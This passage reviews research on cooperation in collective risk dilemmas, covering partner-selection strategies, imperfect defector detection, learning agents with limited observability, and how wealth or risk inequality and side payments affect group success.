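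The closest match to counting before joining is Han, Pereira and Lenaerts's model in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*. Their agents pay a small cost to ask the other members for a commitment, and play only if at least F members commit. Otherwise nobody plays and everyone gets 0, as in the model of Santos and colleagues. Requiring all N members to commit resembles SC, but agents can also settle for fewer. Han and colleagues found that the best F was higher when the dilemma was harsher and when commitments cost more to arrange. Their game was linear too, so F had to be found by trial. In a collective risk dilemma the obvious choice is F = M, but Santos and colleagues did not test OC against such a strategy.

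## Hidden defectors, learning agents and unequal risk

In the formulas, every agent knows which of its partners are defectors, and at most three strategies compete. Santos and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in the simulations for their 2020 paper, where agents can overlook defectors and eight strategies compete.

### Eight strategies and imperfect detection

A strategy in these simulations specifies whether the agent contributes, whether it joins a group with a known defector after a success, and whether it joins one after a failure. These three yes-or-no choices give eight strategies, including C, SC, OC and D. A fifth is a cooperator that refuses defectors only after a success, the reverse of OC. The other three are defectors that refuse other defectors always, only after a success, or only after a failure.

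These choosy defectors make the test harder. The groups had seven members and needed six cooperators, so a group could succeed with one defector but not with two. A defector that always spotted and refused other defectors would be the only defector in every group it joined and would earn the full benefit of 10 each time.

An agent spots each defector in its group with probability q. An agent that refuses any group in which it spots a defector will accept a group with n defectors, not counting itself, with probability (1 − q)^n. Santos and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times, each with 100 agents and 25,000 generations.

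Cooperation collapsed when q was close to 0. Agents that never spot a defector never refuse a group, so the eight strategies reduce to contributing and not contributing. Cooperation also vanished when Santos and colleagues allowed only C and D. The payoffs with b = 10, p = 2 and c = 2 suggest that this happened because cooperators spread only once they make up about 58 per cent of the population, and they start at about half when initial strategies are random.

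Cooperation could take hold once q passed about 0.1, although a higher cost of cooperating required a higher q. C and OC were the main cooperative strategies, with C slightly ahead.

Any member can call off the game, so even a 10 per cent chance of spotting a defector matters. Suppose six cooperators who all refuse known defectors meet one defector, and each checks independently. At least one of them will spot the defector 47 per cent of the time. With five such cooperators and two defectors, at least one cooperator will spot a defector 65 per cent of the time.

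The same veto would be a weakness if agents could mistake a cooperator for a defector, which never happens in the simulations. In a group of seven cooperators who all refuse to play with defectors, each member judges the six others, for a total of 42 judgements. If 1 per cent of judgements were wrong, about a third of such groups would call off a game they were certain to win.

In the printed pseudocode, each agent carries a flag that should be 1 if it won its last game and 0 if it lost. The pseudocode sets the flag to 1 at the start and after every success, but never sets it to 0 after a failure. Code that followed this literally would make every agent behave as if it had just won, so OC would be identical to C. The pseudocode alone doesn't show how the simulations behind the published results handled failures. A replication should add the reset and check that OC is still common.

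### What one observer adds

The simulations treat q as given. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), including Fernando P. Santos, asked how much agents need to see of one another when they have to gather the information themselves. The agents use reinforcement learning, so they learn by trial and error from the rewards their actions bring rather than by copying one another. Each keeps an estimate of the reward from every available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, but 1 per cent of the time it picks at random.

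In every round, each agent chooses a partner, who can't refuse, and the two play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator nothing. Agents decide whom to choose and whether to cooperate based on the last move they have on record for each of the others.

Earlier models of this kind had let everyone see everyone else's last move. When Leung and colleagues restricted agents to the moves their own partners had made against them, fewer than 20 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose to just over 40 per cent when both the chooser and the chosen partner learned from the encounter whom to pick in future. The researchers then had one randomly selected agent watch each game and remember both moves. In a population of 30, mutual cooperation rose above 90 per cent and stayed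 there. With 50 agents it reached about 85 per cent, and adding a second observer raised it above 90.

Watching games adds a modest amount of information. With 30 games in a round, an agent plays in two on average and watches one, so it learns two moves from its own games and two from watching. But the moves it watches can come from agents it would never have chosen. Agents chose about 4.3 different partners per episode with observers and only about 1.5 without them. Without observers, they also did worse when a familiar partner began to defect.

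Partner selection can therefore work with much less information than the formulas for OC assume, at least in pairs. The game has no threshold, so the result doesn't test OC, and Leung and colleagues leave games with more players to future work. Most of their agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, repeating the partner's last recorded move. In a pair, defecting in return hurts only the partner who defected first, but in a group of seven that needs four contributions, an agent that stops contributing also hurts the members who contributed and may cause the group to fail.

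### Leaving a partner for defecting

Under Out-for-Tat, a simpler rule for choosing partners, an agent stays with a partner who has just cooperated and leaves one who has just defected. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, showed that agents can learn this rule on their own. They had 20 agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Before each new round, either player could leave, and both then got a random partner from the available agents. Out-for-Tat spread early, which helped cooperators find one another and stay together. By the end of training, nearly 80 per cent of agents cooperated. When the researchers rematched everyone at random in every round, defection took over.

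Those agents could see what a new partner had done in its previous game. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed that information. Most agents learned to defect in their first game with a stranger, and many stayed for a second game whatever the stranger had done. After that they largely cooperated, and Out-for-Tat became common. Cooperation still reached about 75 per cent, but only after millions of episodes.

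Defecting against strangers discourages agents from exploiting one partner and moving on to the next, because the next one will probably defect too. In a collective risk dilemma, however, this habit would be harmful, because a group of strangers who all defect at first would face the disaster.

Out-for-Tat responds to what the partner did, whereas OC responds to how the group fared. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator would behave the same under either rule, because it does badly exactly when its partner defects. In a threshold game with M = 4, a group of seven succeeds if four members contribute and three defect. An agent using Out-for-Tat would then leave, but an OC would accept the same partners again. Even if learning agents discover Out-for-Tat, that is therefore not evidence that they would also discover OC.

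The experiments with *For the Record* do not clearly favour either rule. Out-for-Tat predicts that winners, too, will turn down a partner who always defected, but in the robot study many winners chose the defector. In the online ratings, winners preferred a team without defectors to a team with one, as Out-for-Tat predicts, but they minded a single defector less than losers did, which fits OC better.

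### Rich and poor members

In all these models, the agents differ only in their strategies. Ramona Merhej, working with Fernando P. Santos and Francisco C. Santos, studied groups whose members also differ in wealth or in their exposure to the disaster. Merhej's models have no partner selection, so groups form at random and nobody can refuse to play.

*Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2021) examines unequal wealth. *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022) extends this work to different group sizes and to agents who misjudge the risk. In the later model, 200 agents usually play in groups of six, and each contributes either a tenth of its wealth or nothing. The target is three times the average contribution. If a group misses it, its members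 lose 70 per cent of their remaining wealth with probability r.

Each agent learns only from its own actions and payoffs. It keeps a score for contributing and a score for not contributing, and after each game it updates them as follows:

score of the action it took = (1 − φ) × old score + x

score of the other action = (1 − φ) × old score

Here x is the change in the logarithm of the agent's wealth, and φ is 0.001, so old results fade slowly. The probability of contributing is e^(s_C) / (e^(s_C) + e^(s_D)), where s_C and s_D are the two scores.

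In the long run, an agent following this rule divides its choices so that the total losses from its two actions are about equal, rather than settling on the action that loses it less. This happens because agents in this game can only keep or lose wealth, so x is never positive, and an action that loses wealth becomes less attractive each time an agent uses it. If an agent lost 0.1 on average by contributing and 0.2 by not contributing, it would contribute about two-thirds of the time, although it would do better to contribute every time.

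Merhej and colleagues gave half the wealth to a fifth of the agents, so each rich agent had four times as much as a poor one. Rich agents contributed more often than agents did when wealth was equal, and poor agents contributed less often. Total contributions hardly changed, but groups failed up to twice as often.

The size of the target explains much of this. A rich agent's contribution covers 83 per cent of it and a poor agent's 21 per cent, so one of each is enough. About a quarter of random groups have no rich members and need five of their six members to contribute. At a risk of 0.3, 95.5 per cent of those groups failed. When two rich members of the same group contributed, much of their money was wasted, because anything above the target brings no further benefit.

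Inequality did less harm in larger groups and eventually helped. At the same risk, the success rate in equal populations fell from 85 per cent in pairs to about 40 per cent in groups of 20. In unequal populations it stayed near 50 per cent, because larger groups were less likely to consist only of poor agents.

People may not behave like these learners. Merhej and colleagues cite experiments in which the rich contributed too little and the poor too much, although inequality made collective success harder in those experiments too. They also cite an evolutionary model in which agents copy one another, which their own agents do not do. Inequality helped cooperation in that model if rich and poor copied each other, but harmed it if agents mostly copied their own class.

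In another test, everyone had the same wealth, but half the agents overestimated the risk and half underestimated it. Small errors had little effect unless the risk was low, but large ones made groups fail more often. When agents mostly met others who shared their view of the risk, those who underestimated it failed more often and lost more.

This could matter for partner selection, because refusing defectors also changes who plays with whom. If cooperators avoid people who see little danger, those people may end up in groups that fail together. The study did not test this, since its agents could not choose whom they played with.

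### When some members have nothing to lose

In *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives* (2022), Merhej, Santos and colleagues gave all agents equal wealth but unequal risk. If a group fails, half the agents face the disaster with probability r + δ and the other half with probability r − δ, so the average risk stays at r. The game and the learning rule are otherwise the same.

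Large differences in risk made groups fail more often. In the most extreme case, failure meant certain disaster for half the agents and no danger for the rest. The safe agents almost never contributed, and only 27 per cent of groups reached the target, compared with about 80 per cent when everyone faced a risk of 0.5.

The agents in danger contributed 58 per cent of the time, no more than the roughly 60 per cent in the population with equal risk, although failure now meant certain disaster for them. Because so many of their partners never contributed, these agents often suffered the disaster even when they did contribute. Under the learning rule, both of their scores therefore kept falling, and they kept switching between the two actions. Setting the total losses from the two actions equal gives a contribution rate of about 57 per cent, very close to the simulation result.

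The same mechanism explains why the populations never settled on universal defection, a result Merhej and colleagues tentatively attribute to population size. If everyone defects, agents at risk keep suffering disasters and become less inclined to defect. Agents that learned in another way might contribute at quite different rates.

As the average risk rose, agents contributed more and reached the target more often, but they kept less of their wealth because the extra contributions did not make up for the greater risk of loss when a group failed.

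Merhej and colleagues then tested payments from high-risk agents to low-risk ones. After a group succeeds, each high-risk member pays 20 per cent of its initial wealth, twice the cost of contributing, into a pool. The low-risk members who contributed share the pool equally. In the extreme case, the payments had these effects.

| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that reach the target | 27% | 96% |
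| How often high-risk agents contribute | 58% | about 50% |
| How often low-risk agents contribute | almost never | almost always |
| Share of initial wealth high-risk agents end with | 49% | 72% |
| Share of initial wealth low-risk agents end with | 100% | 109% |
| Share of initial wealth the population ends with | 74% | 90% |

Both classes ended up richer than they would have been without payments, and groups succeeded more often than in the population with equal risk. But the agents who were already safe finished with more wealth than they started with, while those in danger still lost over a quarter of theirs. Merhej and colleagues acknowledge that the payments leave considerable inequality.

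They also assume that the two classes have already agreed to the payments. High-risk agents pay only after the group has avoided the disaster, when each of them would be better off keeping the money. Someone would have to enforce the agreement, which again raises the question of who would pay for that.

Refusing to play with the safe agents would not have the same effect. In the model of Santos and colleagues, a defector who is refused loses its share of a possible success. In this extreme case, an agent that faces no risk keeps all its wealth whether the group succeeds, fails or never forms. Partner selection can put pressure only on defectors who benefit from the group's success.

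### Paying to find out the risk

In a model by Zhou and colleagues, the risk varies from game to game, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Some agents pay a fee to find out what it is. These adaptive agents contribute if the risk is at or above their tolerance threshold and defect otherwise. They compete with unconditional cooperators and defectors in groups of six that need three contributors.

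When the fee and the tolerance threshold were both low, adaptive agents raised cooperation and group success above the levels reached by unconditional cooperators and defectors alone. When the threshold was high, adaptive agents defected in most games, which lowered cooperation and group success. A higher fee then helped the group by making these agents rarer.

Natural selection did not favour the adaptive agents that helped groups most. Without random changes of strategy, adaptive agents were most likely to take over the population when their threshold was about 0.5. In the simulations with such changes, they improved group success at a threshold of 0.2 and reduced it at 0.6 and 0.8.

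These agents pay to learn about the risk, not about their partners, and they cannot refuse a group. In the simulations of Santos and colleagues, agents spot defectors for free. If they had to pay to check partners, OC would have an advantage over SC that the existing comparisons leave out, because OC needs to check only after a failure.
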